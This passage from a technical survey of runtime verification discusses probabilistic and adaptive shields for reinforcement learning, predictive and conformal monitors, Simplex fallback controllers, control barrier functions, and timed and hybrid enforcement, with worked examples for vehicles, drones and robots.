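Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. One, the optimistic shield, keeps a running total of the extra risk the controller has taken, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it, and assumes the safest choices on all paths that the run did not take. In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.1 to the total. A second would add 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 and push the total over the limit, so the shield allows B only once. This is the first of the two stricter alternatives, and the running total makes it easy to compute. But the optimistic shield fails in the coin example, because each side adds only 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 and the total never includes the other side.

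A pessimistic shield assumes the worst choices on the paths not taken. It is always safe, but in the experiments it gave the controller no more freedom than a shield that tolerates no risk.

Saturated shields lie between these two. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further controller. In the coin example, one saturated shield allows the bad action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Neither is more permissive than the other, so somebody has to choose between them.

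Heck and colleagues base that choice on the controller's behaviour. Their algorithm starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the controller's decisions. It adds a decision to the allowed set if the worst controller that the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters because decisions added early can use up the risk that later ones would need. An online version needs no log and updates the shield after every episode. Updating it after every step would be unsafe. In the coin example, the shield could then approve the bad action on the left in runs that go left, and on the right in runs that go right.

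The table shows results for agents that ignored safety, with a limit of 0.2. Each cell gives the probability of failure and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The second column is for a common type of probabilistic shield that blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by too much.

| Task | No risk allowed | Risk compared with safest action | Online shield | Shield built from a log |
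|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0, 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% |
| Power management | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |
| Drone, small map | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Drone, large map | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

The common shield exceeded the limit in two of the four tasks. On the large drone map, it met the limit and allowed more choices than the new shields, but there was no advance guarantee that it would meet the limit. The new shields met the limit every time and allowed far more choices than the risk-free shield in three tasks. The gain depends on the agent. When an agent on the small drone map chose actions at random, the new shields and the risk-free shield both allowed 72% of choices.

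Heck and colleagues' impossibility result concerns shields that use only the past and the current choice. If the controller had to declare before the coin flip which side it would take its risk on, a shield could allow both safe plans and block their combination. Some methods for learning controllers add safety information to the state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this to guarantee safety during and after training without ruling out the best safe policy, if the safety-relevant probabilities are known. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adds a risk budget to the state and estimates the cost of actions from experience instead of a model. Its guarantee covers the expected cost, and the bound during training depends on how accurate these estimates are.

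### Shields that loosen as they learn

Engineers often know which events are possible but not how likely they are. Brorholt and colleagues start there and estimate the probabilities while a controller learns. Their method counts how often each action leads to each state and turns the counts into probability intervals, which usually narrow as data accumulates. It recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

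Suppose the data puts the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and allows it. As the interval narrows, the two shields come to make the same decision.

The robust shield can prevent its own improvement, because it blocks actions it has too little data on and the agent then never tries them to collect more. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick any action at random. Without this exception, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield allowed one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones. With the exception, the shield cannot prevent every excessive risk during training.

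In one environment, the agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. The table compares the final policies for a risk limit of 5% and a horizon of 100 steps.

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive, robust | 8.27 | about 4% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The adaptive shield was about as safe as the one with perfect knowledge, but the agent earned less than half the reward. Lengthening the horizon to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes to 1.5% and the reward to 1.24. A robust shield is not always the safer choice. In an aircraft collision task, it kept the agent on a route the agent had explored early, although a less familiar route might have been safer.

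*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also works with sets of possible probabilities, but proves that its shield admits exactly those policies that meet the risk limit under the worst probabilities in the set. If the set comes from enough samples to contain the true probabilities with high confidence, the shield is safe with the same confidence. More samples shrink the set, and in the experiments the controllers recovered more of their reward as the number of samples grew.

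## When is a predictive monitor enough, and when is a shield needed?

The shields described so far need control of a channel and either a model of the environment or data to estimate one. A monitor can work without that control or a model, but it reports "false" only once no continuation can avoid the violation, which is often the step in which the violation happens. Predictive monitors are designed to report earlier. If their warnings leave enough time to respond, engineers may not need a shield.

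However, "predictive" has three meanings in this literature, and one of them has nothing to do with the future of the current run.

### Bugs in runs that never happened

Some monitors for concurrent software look for violations in reordered versions of an observed run. *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* (Ang and Mathur, 2024) gives the example of a Java program in which one thread adds an entry to a collection and sets a counter, and another clears the collection and resets the counter. In the observed run, one thread finishes before the other starts, so nothing goes wrong. The monitor swaps neighbouring steps that do not affect each other and finds an order in which the threads interleave and can leave the collection and counter inconsistent.

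For n events, this search can take time proportional to n^α, where α is typically the number of threads. Ang and Mathur's faster algorithm needs only one pass and constant memory, but it checks only whether certain events occur in a certain order. Both methods help testers find bugs that depend on timing, but neither predicts what the program will do next.

The other two kinds of predictive monitor do look ahead. One uses a model to rule out futures the system cannot produce, and the other uses data to forecast the rest of the run.

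### Excluding futures with a model

A three-valued monitor considers every conceivable continuation of the trace. Leucker, in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification* (2012), limits it to the continuations that a model allows. Let P be the program and P̂ a model whose runs include all the runs of P and possibly others. For a prefix u and a property φ, the predictive verdict is

- true, if uw satisfies φ for every continuation w that P̂ allows;
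- false, if uw violates φ for every continuation w that P̂ allows;
- "?" otherwise.

Suppose a car at the traffic light must get green within 60 steps, and in the model an ambulance stays near for at least ten steps. An ambulance arrives when the car has waited 55 steps. Rule 2 then requires rr until after the deadline, so every continuation breaks either rule 2 or the deadline. The predictive verdict on the two rules together is therefore false at step 55. Without the model, the verdict would be "?" until step 60, because the ambulance could leave at any moment.

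The program itself would be the most precise model, but computing the verdict before the first step would then mean deciding whether every run of the program satisfies φ. That is the model checking problem, which can take a lot of computation. A coarser model takes less computation but gives fewer early verdicts. If the model allows every possible run, the result is the ordinary three-valued monitor.

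These verdicts are reliable only if P̂ includes everything that the program can do. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) checks this condition as the system runs. It reuses a design model written in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation for the order and synchronisation of events. Each event first goes through a gate, which rejects the trace if the model does not allow the event. Otherwise, a second component gives the predictive verdict. The tool has four outputs: rejected, true, false and "?".

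The test case is a rover that inspects five waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store. After a high radiation reading, it must return to the entrance and abort the mission. The table shows the number of events between the tool's verdict and the later point at which the trace made the outcome explicit.

| Run | Property | Verdict | Events gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | The rover completes the mission | true | 0 |
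| No hazard | The rover visits all five waypoints | true | 8 |
| High reading, then abort | The rover completes the mission | false | 2 |
| High reading, then abort | A high reading leads to an abort | true | 1 |

The gain of eight events overstates the benefit of the model. It is measured from the last waypoint to the end of the mission, but a three-valued monitor would also report true at the last waypoint, since all five visits have taken place by then. The gains of one and two events depend on the model.

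Early verdicts also depend on the rover following the model. The verdict that a high reading leads to an abort becomes true before the abort only because the model contains no run in which the rover carries on. If a faulty rover does carry on, the gate rejects the trace only at the first illegal event, so prediction gives no advance warning. The tool can warn an operator early that the mission will fail, but it cannot predict that the rover will depart from the model.

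### Forecasting from data

Without a model, a monitor can extrapolate from the current trace or learn from earlier runs. *Back to the Future Extending RTLola with Future Offsets* takes the first approach by adding polynomial regression to a monitoring language, which avoids extensive training. Conformal prediction estimates how far off a forecast may be by measuring the forecaster's errors on runs it was not trained on.

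Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for numerical signals. STL assigns each run x a robustness ρ(x), which is positive if the run satisfies the property with some margin and negative if it violates it. For the property "the aircraft stays above 750 m for the next two seconds", ρ(x) is the lowest altitude in that period minus 750 m. The method has five steps:

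1. Collect independent runs of the system and divide them into a training set and a calibration set of n runs.
2. Train a forecaster on the training set.
3. For each calibration run, compute the error R = ρ(forecast) − ρ(actual run). A positive R means that the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Choose an error rate δ, sort the n errors, and let C be the p-th smallest, where p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.
5. During operation, report that the run will satisfy the property if ρ(forecast) > C.

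The probability that the forecast overestimates a new run's robustness by more than C is then at most δ. The values of ρ consistent with this bound form the prediction region. With δ = 0.05 and 19 calibration runs, C is the largest of the 19 errors. With fewer runs, C is infinite, so the monitor can never report that a run is safe.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the aircraft property in an F-16 simulator with 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05. The bound held in 96 of 100 test runs, and the monitor never wrongly reported safety. They also tested two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, with 200 calibration runs each. For the rule that the car must stay near the centre of its lane, the monitor wrongly reported safety in one of 100 runs for one controller and in none for the other.

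A second version of the method computes a prediction region for the system's state at each future step and assumes the worst case within those regions. It shows which part of a property is in danger, but it has to divide δ among all the steps. For 200 steps and δ = 0.05, it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs instead of 19.

### What the 1 − δ guarantee leaves out

The probability 1 − δ is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new run. Lindemann and colleagues stress that it is not a guarantee for the particular calibration set the engineers collected. It also does not hold separately for each kind of situation, so a monitor with a 95% guarantee may be right almost always in level flight and wrong much more often in steep dives.

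The 95% guarantee is not a detection rate either, because a monitor can satisfy it and still miss every violation. Suppose that 4% of runs end in a violation and that the forecaster predicts a comfortable margin every time. The errors are small in the other 96% of runs, so C is small too, and the monitor reports every run as safe. If the forecast robustness is C or less, the monitor cannot certify that the run is safe, but the theorem gives no probability that the run will fail.

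The guarantee also requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, which is doubtful if the calibration runs come from a simulator. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a guarantee that holds as long as the distance between the two distributions is at most ε, and they test it on simulated drone swarms.

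One distance they consider is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the simulator and the real world differ by at most 0.03, engineers who want 95% in the real world must calibrate for about 98% in the simulator. If the difference could be 0.05, they would have to calibrate for 100%, which no finite number of runs can support. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly and treat it as a parameter that engineers set.

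*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) addresses two other practical problems. Its monitor receives only camera images, so it has to estimate distances and speeds. Engineers can also change the specification without recalibrating, because one calibration covers every property they can build with "and" and "or" from a fixed list of basic ones. Both versions of the monitor achieved the guaranteed coverage on Waymo driving data.

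They also distinguish an episode-wise guarantee, which covers all time steps of a run at once, from a random-time guarantee, which covers one step chosen at random. A monitor that can trigger an alarm at any step needs the episode-wise guarantee. All their properties concern the recent past, such as "the car has kept its distance for the last K steps", so the uncertainty comes from the images rather than the future.

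### Fifteen metres to stop

A correct forecast of a collision can still come too late to prevent it. Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², but braking starts half a second after the command. The vehicle covers 10 · 0.5 = 5 m during the delay and 10² / (2 · 5) = 10 m while braking, so it needs 15 m to stop.

A monitor that extrapolates one second ahead predicts a collision when the obstacle is 10 m away. The prediction is accurate, but even if the brake command follows immediately, the vehicle has only 5 m left when braking starts and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds.

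| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance at the alarm | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 5 m | 0 |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 10 m | 7.1 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 20 m | 17.3 m/s |

At speed v, the monitor has to look 0.5 + v/10 seconds ahead, so no single look-ahead time suits every speed. Looking 2.5 seconds ahead would be enough for speeds up to 20 m/s, but at 5 m/s the alarm would come 12.5 m from the obstacle, when 5 m is enough. Könighofer and colleagues observe that in physical systems, the necessary look-ahead time may not even be known.

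A shield for this vehicle does not use a fixed horizon. It keeps the vehicle in states from which it can still stop, where the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

d ≥ 0.5v + v²/10.

If the shield decides every 0.1 seconds, a vehicle at 10 m/s moves 1 m between decisions. The shield therefore lets the vehicle continue only if it will still be at least 15 m away at the next decision.

A monitor can use the same formula and raise its alarm at the same moment. The alarm is enough if it triggers the brakes automatically. But if it goes to a driver who needs another second to react, the vehicle travels another 10 m in that time, so the alarm must come at 25 m. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore recommends measuring a failure predictor's usable lead time as well as its false alarms and misses.

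### Choosing between a monitor and a shield

The table lists the main considerations.

| | Favours a shield | Favours a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Too short for a person | Long enough for a person |
| Environment | Known well enough to model | No trustworthy model |
| Property | A safe action is always available | No enforcer can guarantee it |
| Response | One correction is acceptable | Several are possible, and the choice needs judgement |
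| Wrong intervention | Cheap | Costly |

When there is too little time for a person to respond, the response must be automatic, but it doesn't necessarily have to come from a shield. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm sets a robot arm's motion command to zero and locks its brakes. In one run, the arm left the safe region at step 206 without this stop, but stayed inside when the monitor raised the alarm at step 154 and triggered it. A shield adds a proof that it always intervenes while a safe response still exists.

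That proof requires a correct model. Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 2.5 m/s². The shield's model still uses 5 m/s², so the shield starts braking at 15 m and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, as it did with the one-second monitor. A data-driven monitor doesn't need the braking rate, but if all its calibration runs took place on dry roads, its guarantee doesn't cover the wet one. Without a trustworthy model, a monitor is therefore the better choice only if representative data exist or a late warning is still useful. Engineers can also use a monitor alongside the shield to check whether the vehicle slows as fast as the model predicts.

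A shield is most useful when a safe action is always available, but only if the controller acts early enough. If one output is safe in every state, as rr is for the three original traffic light rules, checking each output and substituting rr for any unsafe one is enough, and the safety game adds little. In physical systems, even stopping may not be safe. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a mug, which it can put down only if a suitable surface is within reach.

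When no enforcer can guarantee a property, a warning may be the only help available. In the example with the 60-step deadline, no output can satisfy both rules once the ambulance has arrived, but the predictive monitor reports this five steps early. The rover's operator learns two events before the abort that the mission will fail, and can start planning another.

The last two rows of the table matter most when a failure wastes time but does no damage. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms whose controllers convert camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the simulation's state at regular intervals and tried different responses from each saved state.

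Whether an alarm comes in time depends on the response that follows it. One controller failed in 66 runs. In 14 of them, there was at least one moment from which continuing had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. With a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released the object if necessary and pulled back, the number of such runs rose to 33. In other settings, the same script made success less likely.

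Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. Let p be the share of attempts that fail, s the average cost saved per failed attempt by stopping early, and c the cost of interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded. Stopping is worthwhile on average if the false-alarm rate is below

f* = p / (1 − p) · s / c.

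For example, if one attempt in ten fails and s is a quarter of c, then f* is 2.8%. In the experiments, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately was worth using only if its false-alarm rate was at most 2.0–3.3%. A real monitor set to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% was worse than never intervening. The monitors had passed on standard measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but they did not beat never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons based on cost.

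These figures do not apply to collisions. Every failure in the experiments was a timeout, so stopping early saved only the time left in the attempt. If a failure destroys the robot, s may be ten times c. At the same failure rate of one in ten, f* is then above 100%, so stopping is worthwhile however many false alarms there are. The same calculation applies to a shield that sometimes intervenes unnecessarily.

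### Acting on a forecast changes the data

Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. A monitor that only reports does not affect this, but acting on its forecast can, because the system then behaves differently and other people and machines may react.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a chicken-and-egg problem. A car predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps out of a zone of radius r around it. Conformal prediction sets r from data on how far pedestrians strayed from their predicted paths. A smaller r lets the car drive closer or faster, but pedestrians behave differently in front of a faster car, so the data used to set r no longer apply. New data lead to a new r, which changes the car's driving again.

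The method starts with a cautious radius, such as 2 m, that engineers know to be safe. The car drives with this radius for a number of runs to measure how far pedestrians actually stray. Before the car changes its plan, the method adds a margin for the largest change in the pedestrians' paths that the new plan could cause. The guarantee then holds for each new plan, not only after the process has settled. The method doesn't need a full model of pedestrians, but it does need a bound on how strongly they can react to the car, because the margin depends on that bound.

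*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) also adds an offset when it transfers a threshold from one controller to the next. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin that is still valid after the other agents have adapted to it. Even if the other agents don't adapt, a new controller can take the system into states that are rare in the calibration data (*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, 2025).

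The first alarm in a run is less affected because nobody has intervened yet, and the forecast predicts what would happen without intervention. After an intervention, the original calibration no longer covers the rest of the run. The intervention also hides whether the alarm was correct, so the logs of a system that always acts on its alarms are a poor source of new calibration data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could compare the outcomes with and without intervention only because a simulator can return to an earlier state.

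Shields based on a safety game avoid this problem because they allow for every reaction in the model. Probabilistic shields partly avoid it because they use a separate probability for the result of each action in each state, so replacing an action only means using a different probability. This works as long as the state includes everything that influences the reaction. If pedestrians learn over several weeks that the car always yields and start to step out more often, the old probabilities become wrong too.

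### Predictive enforcement and runtime consultants

A model of the system can also improve an enforcer that holds events back. *Predictive Runtime Enforcement* (Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues, 2016) adds a condition called urgency, which requires the enforcer to immediately release the events it has received if the trace already satisfies the property or if every continuation in the model will eventually satisfy it.

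In one example, an application writes letters to a file, and the file is valid only if it ends with "!" or "?". Without a model of the application, the enforcer holds every letter until one of these characters arrives. If the model allows only strings of exactly three letters followed by "!", the enforcer can write each letter to the file immediately. In a second model, some strings never end with either character, and the second letter shows which ones. The enforcer therefore holds the first letter until it sees the second, then decides whether to write them.

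Early release can also prevent a deadlock. In the earlier example of requests and acknowledgements, an enforcer that holds each request may wait forever, because the receiver can't acknowledge a request it hasn't received. If the model guarantees an acknowledgement, the enforcer can release the request immediately. However, the enforcer's guarantee then depends on the model being accurate. In the file example, an application that crashes after two letters leaves an invalid file on the disk.

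For safety properties, this kind of prediction gives no advantage to an enforcer that can block events, because the enforcer never needs to hold an event that is still legal. A shield, however, has to produce an output at every step, so it needs to look ahead even for safety properties. A model that rules out some inputs can enlarge the shield's winning region.

Runtime consultants only recommend actions and leave the decision to the controller or a person. Fisman and Sudit suggest using them in surgery, where they might recommend a change in drug dosage, and in aircraft, where they might recommend a fuel-saving manoeuvre.

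The recommendations depend on a value function, which scores infinite runs. The score can be a yes or no for a property, or a number such as the long-run average reward. One type of consultant recommends actions that lead to the best value still achievable. Another considers only runs that return to the current state. Fisman and Sudit show that, for any property a finite automaton can express, an algorithm can construct a consultant that needs only constant time per step. These properties include liveness properties, which shields cannot generally enforce. With a yes-or-no value function, though, it may be impossible to build a consultant that lists every good action.

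Consultants are also more optimistic than shields, because the best achievable value is taken over all continuations, including those in which the environment cooperates. In the earlier example with states r₀ and r₁, a shield blocks any output that leads to r₁, because the next input could then force an error. A consultant that recommended every action with at least one good continuation would include such an output, because the next input may be harmless.

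## How is enforcement done for physical systems with continuous motion?

The safety game suits a traffic light, which has only a few states and changes in steps. A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, and the car keeps moving between commands. Both complicate the backward calculation that finds the winning region.

The calculation removes losing states in rounds and stops when a round removes nothing. With infinitely many states, it may never stop. Suppose a deviation x doubles in every step whatever the controller does, and x > 1 is an error. The first round removes every x above 1/2, the second every x above 1/4, and so on. Only x = 0 is safe forever, but some unsafe values remain after every round, so the calculation never stops.

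A person can see the answer in this example, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system that combines continuous motion with switches between modes ever reaches an error state. A maximally permissive shield would have to decide this, because it allows an output exactly when the system can still avoid errors afterwards. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar limit for rules that depend on the past. With continuous values, it is typically undecidable whether a controller can always satisfy such rules.

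Enforcers for physical systems therefore usually work with less than the full winning region. de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, state what is enough. Let P be the time between commands, and let R_P(α, s) be the set of states the system may be in one period after taking action α in state s. The engineers need a set C of safe states such that

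for every s in C, there is an action α with R_P(α, s) ⊆ C.

If the system starts in the set of states C and the enforcer allows only actions that leave it in C at the next decision, the system will be in C at every decision. If C is much smaller than the winning region, the enforcer also blocks many harmless actions.

De Niza and colleagues give the example of a drone that must stay inside a fenced rectangle. If the drone can fly 2 m in one period and drift another 3 m before it reverses, the enforcer has to turn it around as soon as it comes within 5 m of the fence.

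### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture obtains C from a fallback controller that is simple enough to analyse, while the main controller is capable but unverified. de Niza and colleagues credit the design to Seto and colleagues, who used control theory to decide where the system should switch between the two.

Let R be the set of states from which the fallback controller would keep the system safe from then on. In every period, a Simplex system does the following:

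1. It measures the current state.
2. It computes which states the main controller's command could lead to by the next decision.
3. If all of them are in R, it passes the command on. Otherwise, it sends the fallback controller's command instead.

The rule has to look one period ahead, because the fallback controller may be unable to help once the system has left R.

In Simplex, steps 1 and 2 are a predictive monitor, and step 3 is an enforcer that replaces the output. Engineers can verify the switching rule and the fallback controller without analysing the main controller. But they have to supply the fallback controller themselves, whereas shield synthesis computes both the corrections and the rule for switching to them.

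The drawback is that R covers only one way of escaping danger. In the earlier braking example, a vehicle at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop. If moving 2 m sideways would clear the obstacle and the vehicle can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², a swerve takes about 0.9 seconds, and the vehicle covers 28 m including the half-second delay. A Simplex system that can only brake takes control 50 m from the obstacle, although the main controller could still steer around it until the vehicle is 28 m away.

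The main controller must also get control back eventually. If it did so as soon as its commands would keep the system in R again, the two controllers could alternate many times a second. Making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it prevents this.

A fallback protects against late commands as well as bad ones. De Niza and colleagues split the processor time reserved for each control task into two parts. If the task has not finished when the first part runs out, a short verified program uses the second part to send a default command, such as "hover". The late command may still arrive, but it is based on old sensor data, so engineers need a rule for whether to use it.

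They tested this on a small drone, with a person at a game controller standing in for an unpredictable program. The enforcer checked each command with a logic solver, but they could not guarantee how long the solver would take. When it took too long, the default hover command kept the drone inside the fence.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the whole command at once. A control barrier function instead limits the command more and more tightly as the system approaches danger. Suppose that the state x changes according to

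ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the command. The engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the set C, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A command is acceptable if

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x),

where γ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. On the boundary, it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross. If the controller asks for u_c, the filter solves

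minimise ‖u − u_c‖² subject to the inequality above,

and sends the result. If u_c is already acceptable, the filter leaves it unchanged. The inequality is linear in u, so this is a quadratic programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

Take a vehicle at speed v and distance d from a stationary obstacle. The command is its acceleration a, and it can brake at up to 5 m/s². Without any delay, it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a suitable function is h = d − v²/10. The inequality then becomes

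a ≤ 5(γh/v − 1).

The table gives the highest acceleration this allows at 10 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | γ = 0.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.5 m/s² | 25 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0 | 15 m/s² |
| 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 15 m | −3.75 m/s² | 0 |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With γ = 0.5, the vehicle must already brake gently at 20 m, although full braking from 10 m would be enough. A maximally permissive shield would not intervene so early. A larger γ leaves the controller more freedom, but the filter then brakes late and hard.

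Finding h is the difficult part. The obvious choice, h = d, fails because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain a, so the inequality doesn't restrict the choice of acceleration. Cano and colleagues point to higher-order barrier functions, which handle constraints of this kind. The function must also account for the machine's limits. If the brakes in the example could manage only 4 m/s², the filter would have no command to send that satisfied the inequality at the boundary.

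### Corrections that real numbers can satisfy

Shields for numerical signals can also run out of acceptable outputs, for a different reason. In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu, Wang and colleagues keep the finite safety game by replacing each numerical condition with a true-or-false variable. The game treats these variables as independent, so its solution can require a combination of values that no actual numbers satisfy.

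In one example, µ is the relative error in an engine's air-fuel ratio. One rule requires |µ| < 0.2 in power mode, and another requires |µ| < 0.02 after a return to normal mode. An ordinary shield may set the first condition to false and the second to true, but no value of µ can satisfy that combination.

Wu and colleagues therefore add two automata to the game. One forbids corrections that no real numbers can satisfy. The other marks inputs that cannot occur, such as time running backwards, so that the shield does not have to handle them. During operation, the shield first chooses which conditions should be true and then computes numbers that satisfy them. It extrapolates from the signal's recent values, and if the result violates a condition, a solver finds a permitted value close to the recent average. Without these steps to keep the signal smooth, µ could jump from 0.19 to −0.19 and still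 obey the rule.

Wu and colleagues built shields for 13 sets of rules from seven applications, including cruise control, drones and blood glucose control. Every correction took less than half a millisecond. The guarantee covers the signal, but not necessarily the machine's behavior. For example, correcting the engine signal µ protects the components that read it, but the engine still burns the wrong mixture. The researchers say that repairing the flawed design is not their goal.

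Kim and colleagues check before deployment that the shield will never run out of safe actions. For rules φ, they require that

for every observation o and every shield memory m, there is an action a such that φ(a, o, m) holds.

The memory allows rules to refer to the past. To keep the check decidable, Kim and colleagues limit these rules to a finite window and a finite number of regions. They also assume that the current state and the action determine the relevant part of the next state.

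The main test involved a simulated robot that had to reach a target using distance sensors. A rule against collisions, on its own, often left the robot moving back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out, so a second rule prohibited repeating a recent action in the same place. Under this second rule, a robot that stays in one place long enough can run out of permitted actions. The check proved that this could happen even with a memory of 100 steps and a fine grid of actions, although it never did in 500 test episodes.

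| Controller | Measure | No shield | Collision rule | Both rules | Both rules, closest safe turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained (A) | Success | 87% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| | Collisions | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without sensor data | Success | 22% | 40% | 47% | 69% |
| | Collisions | 78% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The remaining collisions occurred because the shield's sensors missed part of an obstacle. The check proves that some action always satisfies the rules for the observed distances, but it can't prove that the observation is complete. The robot moves a set distance in each step and carries no speed into the next, so looking one step ahead is enough. A car would need rules that account for its stopping distance. Kim and colleagues list the time needed to compute a safe action as an open problem.

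### Acting between two ticks

The timed shields of Bloem and colleagues treat time as continuous but restrict what else can be continuous. Their rules are timed automata, whose clocks all run at the same rate, so a tool can group the infinitely many clock values into a finite number of sets, called zones, and solve the game exactly.

In one example with clocks x and y, output a is legal while 1 < x < 5 and 2 < y < 5, and output b is legal while 4 < x < 8 and 3 < y < 6. If both clocks start at 0, a pre-shield offers output a from time 2, both outputs from time 4, and only output b from time 5. Shortly before time 6, it removes the option of waiting.

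Returning control is harder than in the untimed case, because a fault may have changed the controller's clocks and the shield can't read them. The shield therefore estimates the controller's state using fault models, such as one in which the controller reset a clock too early or swapped two clocks. It returns control once all the models that fit the later outputs give the same state. This guarantee assumes a single, temporary fault. Covering every fault of a given type takes an exponential number of models, and if the controller never resets a clock, the shield may never determine that clock's value.

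Bloem and colleagues tested timed post-shields on a simulated platoon of cars that had to stay more than 5 m apart. The table shows results for controllers trained without a shield. The paper gives the number of runs per row as 1,000 in one place and 10,000 in another.

| Cars | Crashes without shield | Crashes with shield | Reward without shield | Reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 0 | 747 | 915 |
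| 4 | 13 | 0 | 1,070 | 685 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 638 | 617 |
| 8 | 85 | 0 | 477 | 495 |
| 10 | 983 | 0 | 170 | 608 |

The shield improved the reward most where crashes had been frequent. With four cars, it reduced the reward by more than a third. The leading car accelerated and braked at random, so it rarely went from full speed to a standstill. Driving close behind it usually earned more reward, but the shield has to allow for the rare case where the leading car brakes all the way to a standstill.

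Distances and speeds, unlike clocks, change at varying rates. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* uses hybrid automata, in which each state, or mode, has its own differential equations. Each mode also has conditions that must hold while the system is in it. The enforcer calculates when the motion will break one of these conditions and can intervene at that moment, even between two ticks.

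In the paper's example, a car travels at 10 m/s, 95 m behind a car moving at a constant 13.9 m/s. The gap must stay above 10 m. A faulty controller sends one event per second and accelerates until the gap closes. The table lists the enforcer's interventions.

| Time | Controller's command | What the enforcer does | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | Accelerate | Delays it until 1.29 s | Gap too small to accelerate |
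| 5.22 s | None | Inserts "cruise" | Gap falls below 100 m |
| 9.00 s | Accelerate | Suppresses it | Gap is only 79 m |
| 10.67 s | None | Inserts "decelerate" | Current mode's condition is about to fail |

Responses took 4.67 milliseconds on average. An enforcer that could act only on the ticks would have had to intervene either at 5 s, before it was necessary, or at 6 s, when the condition no longer held.

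The method works only for classes of hybrid automata whose reachable states a computer can calculate. These include timed automata and some systems whose variables change at rates within fixed bounds, but not systems with arbitrary differential equations. The enforcer can also intervene when no collision is near if the automaton is stricter than safety requires. At the first intervention, the gap was about 99 m and growing, and the paper's formula gives a safe speed of roughly 35 m/s at that distance. The enforcer delayed the command to accelerate because the automaton permits acceleration only above 100 m.

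### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Another option is to keep the finite game and place the motion on a grid. Cano and colleagues do this for limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They call these limits of order 1, 2 and 3. With time steps of length 1 and positions s₁, s₂, s₃, …, the acceleration at step t is

sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂.

If a car moves from position 10 to 14 and then to 17, its acceleration is 17 − 28 + 10 = −1.

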